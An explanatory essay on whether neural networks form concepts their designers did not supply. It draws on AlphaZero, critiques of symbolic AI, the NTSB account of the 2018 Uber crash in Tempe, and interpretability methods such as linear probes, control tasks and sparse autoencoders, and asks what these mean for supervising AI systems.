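# Do learned systems form concepts their designers did not supply, and what does that mean for supervising them?

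## What does it mean for designers to supply a system's concepts?

Every artificial intelligence system sorts its inputs into kinds. A chess program separates good positions from bad ones, a photo library groups pictures by their contents, and a household robot has to treat a mug as something to grasp and a table edge as something to avoid. In older systems, people wrote these categories by hand. Most current systems are neural networks, programs that adjust a very large set of internal numbers until their outputs are correct. Their designers write a learning procedure instead of the categories. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work, people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn."

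Chess has examples of both designs. Stockfish won a major computer chess championship in 2016 using categories its programmers had chosen. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists many of the features Stockfish used to judge a position, including the value of the pieces, their mobility, pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. Each feature had a weight, and the raw evaluation was the weighted sum v = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) lists the feature values for position s and w lists the weights. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program introduced in the paper, has no such list. It learned by playing against itself, overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and lost no games in their 100-game match. If king safety affects AlphaZero's choices, the network learned it during training.

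That possibility matters for supervising such a system, which means instructing, rewarding, monitoring, questioning or stopping it to keep its behaviour acceptable. An instruction to keep the king safe works only if the system has some counterpart of the idea of king safety.

### Inside a network

An image-classifying network takes a photograph and names what is in it, such as a sparrow, a duck or a mug. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes such a network as layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The first layer works on the pixels, the second on the output of the first, and the last produces a score for each possible answer. The numbers a layer computes for a photograph are the layer's *activations*,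 and their pattern is the network's *representation* of the photograph at that layer.

The weights start out random, so at first the answers are useless. Training repeatedly compares the network's answers with the correct ones and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody specifies what the middle layers compute. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reviews the standard account, in which the early layers come to respond to colours and textures, the middle ones to body parts such as eyes and ears, and the last ones to whole animals. In the bird example, one of the middle layers would come to respond to beaks.

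Sometimes a single neuron roughly represents a concept such as "beak", but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Räz mentions one that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore usually look for a *concept direction*, a direction in the space of activations along which a concept is more or less present. Suppose a layer has only three neurons, so its activations are a list of three numbers. A sparrow photograph produces the activations h = (2, 1, 0), a mug photograph produces h = (0.5, −1, 3), and the beak direction is φ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection φᵀh, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, measures how strongly the beak concept is present. It is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 for the sparrow and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 for the mug. Researchers can test the direction by adding a multiple of φ to the mug's activations, which should push the network's answer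 towards birds. If it doesn't, φ is probably the wrong direction or the network doesn't use it.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. Concepts may not all take this form, however. Barez and colleagues list counterexamples in which networks spread a concept over curved or interacting structures, and they treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also warn that a direction that works may be only one of several places where the network encodes the concept.

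### What counts as a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a unit of knowledge. The knowledge must be useful for solving some task, and the unit must contain nothing irrelevant. They test whether one agent can pass the concept to another and whether the second agent then does better. In their example, a person who has grasped the concept of a beak can find beaks on birds they have never seen before. Barez and colleagues define concepts similarly but emphasize reuse across contexts, and they say that a concept need not have a natural human description. Together, these definitions describe a concept as a reusable unit of knowledge that groups cases together and helps a system perform a task.

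Philosophers have asked for more than correct classification. Räz separates a concept's extension, the things it applies to, from its meaning, which includes what follows from applying it. Anyone who has the concept of a beak knows that beaks belong to animals, sit on heads and open to take in food. A network might pick out exactly the right photographs without representing any of these facts. Räz points out that where people see an aeroplane, a network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz calls even this theory of concepts undemanding, because it requires no consciousness or mental states.

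Freiesleben gives concepts two roles: determining which things they apply to and enabling certain tasks. Both come in degrees. A child may, for example, add positive numbers well but fail on negative ones. Freiesleben uses these roles to test whether part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must change what the network can do with the concept. A pattern that becomes active for beaks but has no effect on what the network can do with that concept fails the test. Freiesleben also reports Boge's more sceptical position that networks have only "functional concept proxies", which play a concept's role in inference in certain contexts but lack its semantics and its ties to other concepts.

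A concept must also allow for mistakes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses how the language model Claude misapplied the term "Golden Gate Bridge" to its own physical form after researchers manipulated its activations. Calling that an error requires a standard that doesn't depend on what the user of the concept takes to be correct. Mollo and Millière, whom the paper cites, argue that training provides this standard because it selects internal states for their effects, which gives those states a function they can fail to perform.

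The looser definition is enough for finding out what information a network uses. The stricter ones start to matter when someone gives the pattern a human name, because people will draw inferences from the name that the looser definition doesn't justify. For example, someone who reads "beak" on a monitoring screen will infer "animal".

A *conceptual scheme* is the whole set of categories and relations a system uses to describe its world. The closest idea in the literature on networks is Räz's "conceptual space". Its main point is that a network has limited capacity, so representing one concept leaves less room for others. Representing horns is useful if the network has to recognise cows, but wastes capacity if it only has to separate cats from dogs. Human languages similarly differ in how many colour categories they name, and Räz describes work that explains the difference as a trade-off between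 accuracy and economy.

### How designers supply concepts

A *supplied concept* is one that designers deliberately build into a system through code, labels or a required intermediate output. Most directly, a programmer could write a beak detector by hand, as Stockfish's programmers wrote code to evaluate king safety. Designers can also require a network that identifies birds to report the shape of the beak before it names the species, which makes beak shape an intermediate step in the computation.

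Labels give a network part of a concept's extension, the set of things the concept applies to, but not its meaning. The people who sort the training photographs use everything they know about birds, but the network receives only the sorted photographs. It may then find some other rule that sorts them equally well. Freiesleben cites the possibility that a network given photographs labelled "husky" and "wolf" tells them apart by the snow in the background.

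Designers make three other choices that shape a network's concepts without naming any: the architecture (how the neurons connect), the training objective and the data. Image networks commonly use convolution, which applies the same small pattern-matcher at every position, so a beak in the corner is treated the same as one in the middle. The objective affects how fine the concepts must be. A network that only has to tell birds from mugs can rely on whether there is a beak, while one that has to name the species of finch needs finer distinctions. The data limits which examples the network can learn from. If every bird in the training set is a duck, the network will learn only about flat beaks.

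### Three systems compared

AlphaZero sits near one end of the scale. Its network takes a chess position and produces a list of move probabilities p and a number v, the predicted result. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these to explore possible continuations and returns an improved list of move probabilities, π. When the game ends with result z (−1, 0 or +1), training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

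l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term of AlphaZero's training loss rewards predicting the game's result, the second rewards matching the output of its search, and the third keeps the weights small. The formula contains no chess concepts beyond winning, drawing and losing. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games that it played against itself.

Language models such as Claude or ChatGPT belong much further along. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe these models as trained on massive amounts of human-generated data, then fine-tuned on expert human examples and preferences. Nobody writes "beak" into a language model's code, but people used the word many times in the training text, alongside other words they associate with it. If researchers find a beak direction in the model, they cannot easily tell whether it formed because beaks are a useful category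 for understanding the world or because the text already used that category.

A robot that learns from demonstrations is harder to classify. Its *policy*, the part that turns observations into actions, is trained on recordings that pair camera images with a human operator's movements. An operator putting away toy ducks might always grip them just behind the beak. The recordings contain no labels and no word for a beak, but the grips reflect how the operator divides the duck into parts. Human concepts therefore reach the robot through the operator's behavior, and more of them come in when the designers start from a network already trained on text and captioned pictures.

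AlphaZero is the clearest test because it could not have copied its concepts from human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the trained network, and stresses that the program had never seen a human game and that nothing in its objective favoured human-like play. Schut and colleagues point out other advantages of using chess. Players have developed its concepts over centuries, so there is a fair record of what humans know, and ratings measure the strength of people and machines on the same scale.

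The drawback of this approach is that each trained network is narrow. AlphaZero's method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Results from board games are therefore only suggestive for language models or robots. The approach is still in use, though. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that David Silver's startup, valued at $5 billion, wants to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game players.

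### No system starts from nothing

Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus thought this badly overstated. His paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats cognition as a function, f(a, r, k, e), of built-in algorithms (a), representational formats (r) and knowledge (k), together with experience (e). A true blank slate would have no built-in formats or knowledge and only the most basic algorithms. AlphaZero has a good deal of all three. Its programmers gave it the rules, the layout of the board, the tree search and the convolutional layers. Even an ordinary network, Marcus adds, reflects decisions about the number of layers, the meaning of the inputs and the learning rule, which researchers seldom discuss as built-in assumptions.

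Silver and colleagues themselves list the domain knowledge they used, including perfect knowledge of the rules and inputs that mark each type of piece, the right to castle and the repetition of positions, but it was unclear how much of this the program needed. Marcus expected it to play worse if more were taken out, and he was wrong about the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero, which matched AlphaZero at all three board games without knowledge of the rules. MuZero learns its own model for looking ahead, and its designers attached no meaning to that model's internal states, which only have to predict moves, results and rewards. But MuZero kept the tree search and the convolution, so Marcus's point still holds for those two.

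Whether a concept was supplied is a matter of degree, and it makes more sense to ask about one concept at a time than about a whole system. In AlphaZero, the right to castle is a supplied concept because it has its own input. The number of knights on the board is nearly supplied, since it is a simple count over the inputs. Convolution strongly biases the network toward treating a local pattern much the same wherever it occurs. King safety has no input, label or term in the objective. If the network represents it, that is because the rules and the search made it useful to learn, though no one had stated it. Marcus is right that AlphaZero did not begin with nothing, but that doesn't mean its designers supplied the concept of king safety.

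### Human concepts and machine concepts

Whether people share a concept is a separate question from where it came from. Researchers illustrate it with two overlapping circles, a diagram that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, credit to earlier work by Kim. One circle, H, holds the concepts that humans have, and the other, M, holds those that machines have. The overlap, M∩H, holds the shared concepts, H−M holds those only humans have, and M−H holds *machine-only concepts*. The standard illustration of M−H is a move that surprised both the commentators and the Go champion Lee Sedol, the 37th in his second game against DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. A good move alone does not prove that AlphaGo had a new concept, and Hewitt and colleagues say only that it may have had one.

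The set of human concepts, H, also changes over time. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so "smartphone" entered H within living memory, and a concept stops being machine-only as soon as somebody learns it. Schut and colleagues tried to make AlphaZero's chess concepts human in this sense by teaching them to grandmasters.

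Whether designers supplied a concept doesn't determine whether it falls in the overlap. The snow detector shows that a label can fail to put the intended concept into M at all. If AlphaZero has the concept of king safety, that concept is in the overlap even though nobody supplied it.

Hewitt and colleagues expect that even the concepts in the drawing's overlap, which look shared, will differ on careful inspection. Their example is a single neuron that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative. The OpenAI researchers who found it called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that the match with the human concept is partial and that nobody has yet worked out where the two differ.

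## What happens when designers fix the concepts in advance?

In the first few decades of artificial intelligence research, programmers usually gave a program all its concepts at the start. They chose a set of symbols, each naming a thing, a property or a relation, and wrote rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Given "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", a program could derive that Socrates is mortal. This approach is called symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI". It appeals to people who have to supervise these programs, because every concept a program uses is written down and can be looked up.

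The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the approach skipped most of the work. His paper *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) imagines a hungry person in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging just out of reach. A programmer might set the problem up like this:

- PERSON is at DOOR, CHAIR is at WALL, and BANANAS hang above CENTRE.
- PERSON can push CHAIR, or stand on it, if both are in the same place.
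- PERSON can grasp BANANAS if CHAIR is at CENTRE and PERSON is standing on it.

The program then works backwards from the goal. Grasping the bananas requires standing on the chair at the centre, which requires pushing the chair there, which requires walking to the wall. The plan is these steps in reverse order. It is correct, but the program would have found the same plan if the programmer had written X7 instead of CHAIR throughout.

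Brooks objected that nobody gives such a program a photograph of the room, though a young child could look at one and suggest what to do. Instead, the researcher picks out three objects, leaves out the curtains and the pattern on the floor, and gives the program a description in which almost everything is relevant. Brooks considered this abstraction the essence of intelligence, and once the researcher has done it, the program only has to search.

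The right description also depends on the task. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) discusses the classic version of the puzzle, with monkeys and boxes, and points out that deciding whether the bananas are rotten might require quite a different representation. The list above has no entry for colour or smell, and the program cannot add one.

Brooks's medical example is MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed bacterial infections using rules written with the help of doctors. Brooks accepted that it did this expertly, but it had no model of what a human being is or what can plausibly happen to one. If a doctor entered that a patient's aorta had ruptured and that the patient was losing a pint of blood a minute, MYCIN would look for a bacterial cause. Even if all its rules were true and its inferences valid, it would be useless to this patient, because it could describe an illness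 only as an infection.

A scheme can also contain the right category but put it in an odd place. Paul Taylor, who works on computing in medicine, gives an example in *Insanely complicated, hopelessly inadequate* (London Review of Books). One standard terminology for medical records treats arteries as a kind of soft tissue, which is reasonable if soft tissue means anything that isn't bone. But this makes an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, a soft-tissue disorder, which is not how doctors talk. A program that reasons from the terminology would apply the classification even where a doctor would know to ignore it.

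### Whose perceptual world?

Brooks had two further objections, which apply even if the researchers describe the room well. Both concern what he called the *Merkwelt*, a biologist's term for the world as a creature perceives it. First, every species has its own *Merkwelt*, depending on its senses, and so will every kind of robot. A description in terms of chairs and bananas suits a creature with human eyes but may suit a robot with sonar very badly. Second, researchers get their descriptions by introspection, which is a poor guide even to human perception. Most people, for example, never notice the large blind spot in each eye. People may use the category "chair" to talk to one another, while their brains use something else to move around furniture.

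Brooks's own robots did not use such descriptions. Allen, the first of them, measured distances by sonar and treated each echo as a repulsive force that fell with the square of the distance. If echo i comes from distance dᵢ in the direction of the unit vector uᵢ, the total force is F = −Σ uᵢ/dᵢ². An obstacle one metre ahead pushes Allen backwards with strength 1, an obstacle two metres to its left pushes it to the right with strength 0.25, and Allen moves in the direction of the sum. When someone approached, Allen scurried away. It had no symbol for a person or a wall. Brooks thought that "the world is its own best model", so Allen did not consult a stored map either.

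How different this is from symbolic AI is debatable. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, concludes that Brooks's robots have as much or as little representation as traditional systems, and that Brooks gave up central control rather than representation. Allen's designers still supplied a concept, though a minimal one, when they decided that anything that returns an echo is something to avoid.

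Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, accepts that a surprising amount of skilled activity needs no concepts and asks what a creature gains by having them. A creature with concepts can notice a property that several things share and consider whether other things might have it too. It can also recognise an object as one it has met before. Allen could do neither. It could avoid a person standing in its way, but it could not work out that this was the person who had been on the other side of the room a minute earlier.

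### Are there objects to name?

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith traced symbolic AI's trouble to its picture of the world. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quoted in Keer's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), describes that picture as one of "discrete, well-defined, mesoscale objects exemplifying properties and standing in unambiguous relations". Mesoscale objects are roughly everyday in size, like chairs. Smith's example is Georgian Bay in Ontario. On a map, its islands have clean outlines and are easy to count. In an aerial photograph that also shows the rock under the water, it is hard to say where an island ends or how many there are, because the answer depends on how much rock has to show before it counts as an island. Logic works well once the objects are defined, as they are on the map. Defining them from something like the photograph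 is the hard part, and symbolic AI started with that already done.

Cantwell Smith thought this explained why neural networks succeeded where logic had failed. In Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he contrasts long chains of inference over a few strongly related variables with shallow inference over a huge number of weakly related ones. A network given an X-ray can keep details of a tumour that might matter for treatment, such as its density, contrast and shape, whereas a symbolic program would keep only the statement that the patient has lung cancer. He calls dividing the world into objects and properties "registering" it. He thought some networks, such as those that play games, were learning to do this themselves, while others copied it from people's labels.

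He did not think this was enough. In his terms, both kinds of AI do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations without any grasp of what they are about. People at their best have "judgment", which means they know their representations can be wrong, care whether they are, and give up those that conflict with the world. If his coffee cup seemed to jump two inches into the air, he would suspect that he had blinked or that somebody had knocked the desk. If no such explanation worked, he might conclude that he needed to replace his whole way of describing the situation.

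It is hard to say what would count as evidence against Cantwell Smith's view. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, a tribute written after his death, Mitchell holds that his point applies fully to language models, because they learn from writing in which people have already divided up the world. Gold medals in mathematics competitions don't change her mind, because she counts solving those problems as reckoning. By that standard, it seems that no performance on a task could settle the question. Keer, a sympathetic reader, admits to being unsure when Cantwell Smith is describing a specific mechanism and when he is sketching an ideal, and people often fall short of that ideal too. Still, the coffee cup example suggests that an engineer could check whether a system treats an impossible observation as a sign that its own description is wrong.

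### The case for writing concepts down

Concepts fixed in advance leave things out, but they can still be useful. In *Making AI Meaningful Again* (2021), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith (not the Smith discussed above) defend *ontologies*, which in computing are formal lists of the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. They argue that a network trained on text learns statistical patterns among words without grasping what the words mean. They propose combining machine learning with ontologies and logic that people write, so that a system can draw exact conclusions and people can check how it reached them.

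Gary Marcus, the critic of AlphaZero's blank slate, makes a similar argument with Ernest Davis in their book *Rebooting AI*. As Taylor reports in the London Review of Books, they think that understanding the word "car" requires knowing about cars as well as how people use the word. The Cyc project, the most ambitious attempt to write such knowledge down, set out in 1984 to put common sense into computable form. To represent Martin Luther burning a papal bull, its builders had to separate the burning as a social event, which his followers attended, from the burning as combustion, and the document that burned from the papal authority it stood for. After more than a thousand person-years of effort, Cyc held over 24 million facts, but Marcus and Davis concede that it did not bring the advance in machine understanding that its builders had hoped for.

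Narrower schemes have done better. Babylon Health built an app that advised patients using a diagram of causes and effects, in which probabilities were attached to the links between diseases, symptoms and risk factors. The app made bad mistakes, but its researchers could trace one kind of mistake through the diagram. Chest pain raised the estimated chance that the patient was obese, obesity raised the estimated chance of diabetes, and the program then proposed diabetes, which doesn't explain chest pain. The researchers added a step that calculated how the symptoms would change if a doctor cured each candidate disease. Diagnoses became significantly more accurate, especially in cases that doctors found difficult.

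Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of the field counts against all such projects. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, researchers dropped hand-designed features such as edges and cylinders for networks that build in little more than convolution. Each time, human knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from a general method that could use more computing power. Sutton concludes that designers should stop building in simple ideas of space,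 objects or other agents, and build in only the means of discovering them.

Sutton and Cantwell Smith therefore both oppose fixing the scheme in advance, Sutton because of the track record and Cantwell Smith because of what he thinks the world is like. The track record is strong evidence about performance, but none of the four contests' scores measured whether people could find out why a program had made a mistake. Landgrebe and Barry Smith care about that, and so does anyone who has to investigate an accident.

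### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The fullest account is its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

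The car's learned perception software turned data from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. It assigned each object to one of four classes that Uber's engineers had chosen: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms, as something the development of automated driving relies on.

The class mattered because the software used it to predict where an object would go. Each class had a typical goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, this was normally to continue along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, a list of its previous locations. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians had no explicit goal either unless they were near a crosswalk. The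 software could still predict that a pedestrian would cross the road, but only from observed movement, and only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's history and so lost its direction of travel. A system needs at least two positions and the time between them to estimate a velocity v. It can then predict the object's position τ seconds ahead as x + vτ, where x is the current position. With only one position, it can't estimate v and has to predict from the class alone. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 5.5 metres in 3.9 seconds, enough to get from the edge of one lane well into the next.

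This is what the car recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
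| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian in good time. She was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the system always predicted that she would stay out of it. Even when the system kept her in one class long enough to build up some history of her movement, the goal it attached to "vehicle" or "bicycle" led it to predict that she would travel along the road instead of across it.

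At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her to the right, as if she were standing still. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and only hard braking could have prevented a collision. The car was travelling at 43 miles an hour and was about 22 metres away. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of v²/2d, or roughly 8.5 metres per second squared, and Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. It had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so reaching 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds.

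Uber had programmed the car to do nothing for one second in such an emergency. The company worried about false alarms, and it wanted to give the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began. The second ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the collision was unavoidable, and the design did not allow full braking only to make an impact less severe. The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, but it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

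### The operator

The NTSB listed the operator first in its finding of probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

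The NTSB also examined Uber's safeguards. People are very poor at watching for an automated system's rare failures, and they get worse as the failures become rarer. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It recorded its operators on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

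Volvo's system also relied on categories its designers had chosen, including pedestrians and cyclists, so supplied concepts alone do not explain the car's failure.

### What the scheme left out, and what it recorded

Uber's scheme lacked the concept of a person crossing the road where there is no crosswalk, though the company's staff had it. Uber's training for operators covered jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But nobody had put the concept into the software's list of goals, and the software could not add it.

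Mitchell recalls a children's book about a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world, with a room for each category. The last door is labeled "Everything Else" and opens onto the outside world. Uber's scheme also had a catch-all class, "other", and the software treated any object in it as stationary.

Cantwell Smith's coffee cup example applies here as well. According to the car's record, a vehicle turned into an unknown object, then back into a vehicle, and then into a bicycle, all within three seconds, which things on roads don't do. A driver with the same impression would conclude that they didn't yet know what they were looking at, and would slow down. Uber's software accepted each new class and discarded the evidence that all of them belonged to one object moving steadily in one direction. Kirsh lists the ability to re-identify things among the benefits of having concepts,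 but here a change of concept destroyed that ability. A rule that kept the object's history when its class changed would have preserved her direction of travel, without requiring any deep commitment to the world.

Uber added that rule. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, lists the changes made by the time testing resumed in December 2018. The software now kept an object's previous locations when its class changed, and it no longer waited a second before responding to an emergency. It could also brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it couldn't prevent. The final report adds that the software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software, the simulated car classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original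 moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the new version contained other changes, the result doesn't show how much any single rule contributed.

Investigators could be this specific because the classification scheme was written down. They could see how the software had classified the woman at each moment, look up what followed from that classification, and identify the rule that made the software lose her direction of travel. Some current driving systems still keep a list of classified objects, which makes this kind of inquiry possible. If designers followed Sutton's advice to stop building in objects and agents, investigators could no longer do this unless they had another way to tell what a network had learned.

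The written part of the system also had limits as evidence. The NTSB could trace what followed from each class, but it explains much less fully why the software assigned those classes. It links the failure to recognise a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk and to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Explaining why the perception software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a bicycle would require looking inside that software, because the list of classes contains only its outputs.

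## How can researchers tell which concepts a network has?

Researchers have three main ways of looking inside a network to find out what it represents, and each can give misleading results. They can train a probe to read a concept they have chosen, use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts they haven't chosen, or alter the activations and see how the network's behavior changes.

### Reading a chosen concept

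A *probe* is a small model that learns to read one concept from a network's activations, while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version to study what each layer contributes. For a list of activations h, it computes

s = wᵀh + b and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts w and b on examples that people have labelled. If it succeeds, w is a concept direction.

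Suppose a layer has two neurons, and a researcher wants to know whether it represents beaks. Four photographs give these activations:

| Photograph | Activations | Beak? | Score s after training | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (2, 0) | Yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| Duck | (4, 2) | Yes | 1 | 0.73 |
| Mug | (1, 1) | No | −1 | 0.27 |
| Kettle | (3, 3) | No | −1 | 0.27 |

Neither neuron is a beak detector. The first gives 2 and 4 for the birds but 1 and 3 for the other objects, so no threshold separates them, and the second has the same problem. The probe starts with w = (0, 0) and b = 0, which makes every probability 0.5. Each photograph then changes w by (y − p)h, where y is 1 if there is a beak and 0 if there isn't. The four changes add up to

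0.5(2, 0) + 0.5(4, 2) − 0.5(1, 1) − 0.5(3, 3) = (1, −1).

So the first step of training finds the right direction, which is the first neuron's activation minus the second's. That difference is 2 for both birds and 0 for the other two objects, so setting b to −1 puts the boundary halfway between. A new photograph of a finch with activations (5, 2) would score 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, giving a probability of 0.88.

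A success like this shows that the activations contain enough information to tell these photographs apart, but not that the direction means "beak". It could mean "feathers", since the sparrow and the duck also have feathers and the mug and the kettle don't. Räz points out that picking the best match from a list of candidate concepts doesn't solve the problem, because the right concept may not be on the list.

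The probe may also have learned the concept from the labels instead of finding it in the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict that. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define

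selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on the random tags, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high score on the random tags suggests that it could have memorised most of its part-of-speech answers too. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy on parts of speech.

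The choice of control matters too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control task. The ideal model for the control therefore just memorises each word's tag, and the task bears little resemblance to language. Researchers now often design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position removed that advantage, and all 50 main probes still beat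 their controls.

### Finding features without labels

Probes can find only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many, without any labels. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard form:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

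The first equation turns the activations h into a much longer list z, which records how active each feature is. The function σ keeps these numbers from going negative and sets most of them to zero. The second equation rebuilds the activations by adding up the active features' directions, which are the columns of W₂. Training reduces

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z),

where the first part is the reconstruction error and R(z) is a penalty for using too much feature activity. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest features.

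Suppose the autoencoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly by using 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or by using 5 of the third alone. If the penalty is α times the sum of the feature activities, it is 7α for the first solution and 5α for the second, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that such features correspond to concepts. They look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a description, or have a language model write one. They have used the method mostly on language models, but also on networks that control robots.

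A feature with a sensible description shows that some direction responds to a recognisable kind of input and helps to rebuild the activations, but not that the network itself divides things up that way. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random starting values. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them. For a much smaller model the figure was 42 per cent. Many of the unmatched features had good descriptions, so a researcher who trained only one autoencoder would have no reason to suspect them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically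 useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues got a more encouraging result with 96 autoencoders trained on an older model, GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They used a smaller set of features and a looser rule for matching, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them made little difference to the model's predictions. As a group, though, these features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided that region along different directions.

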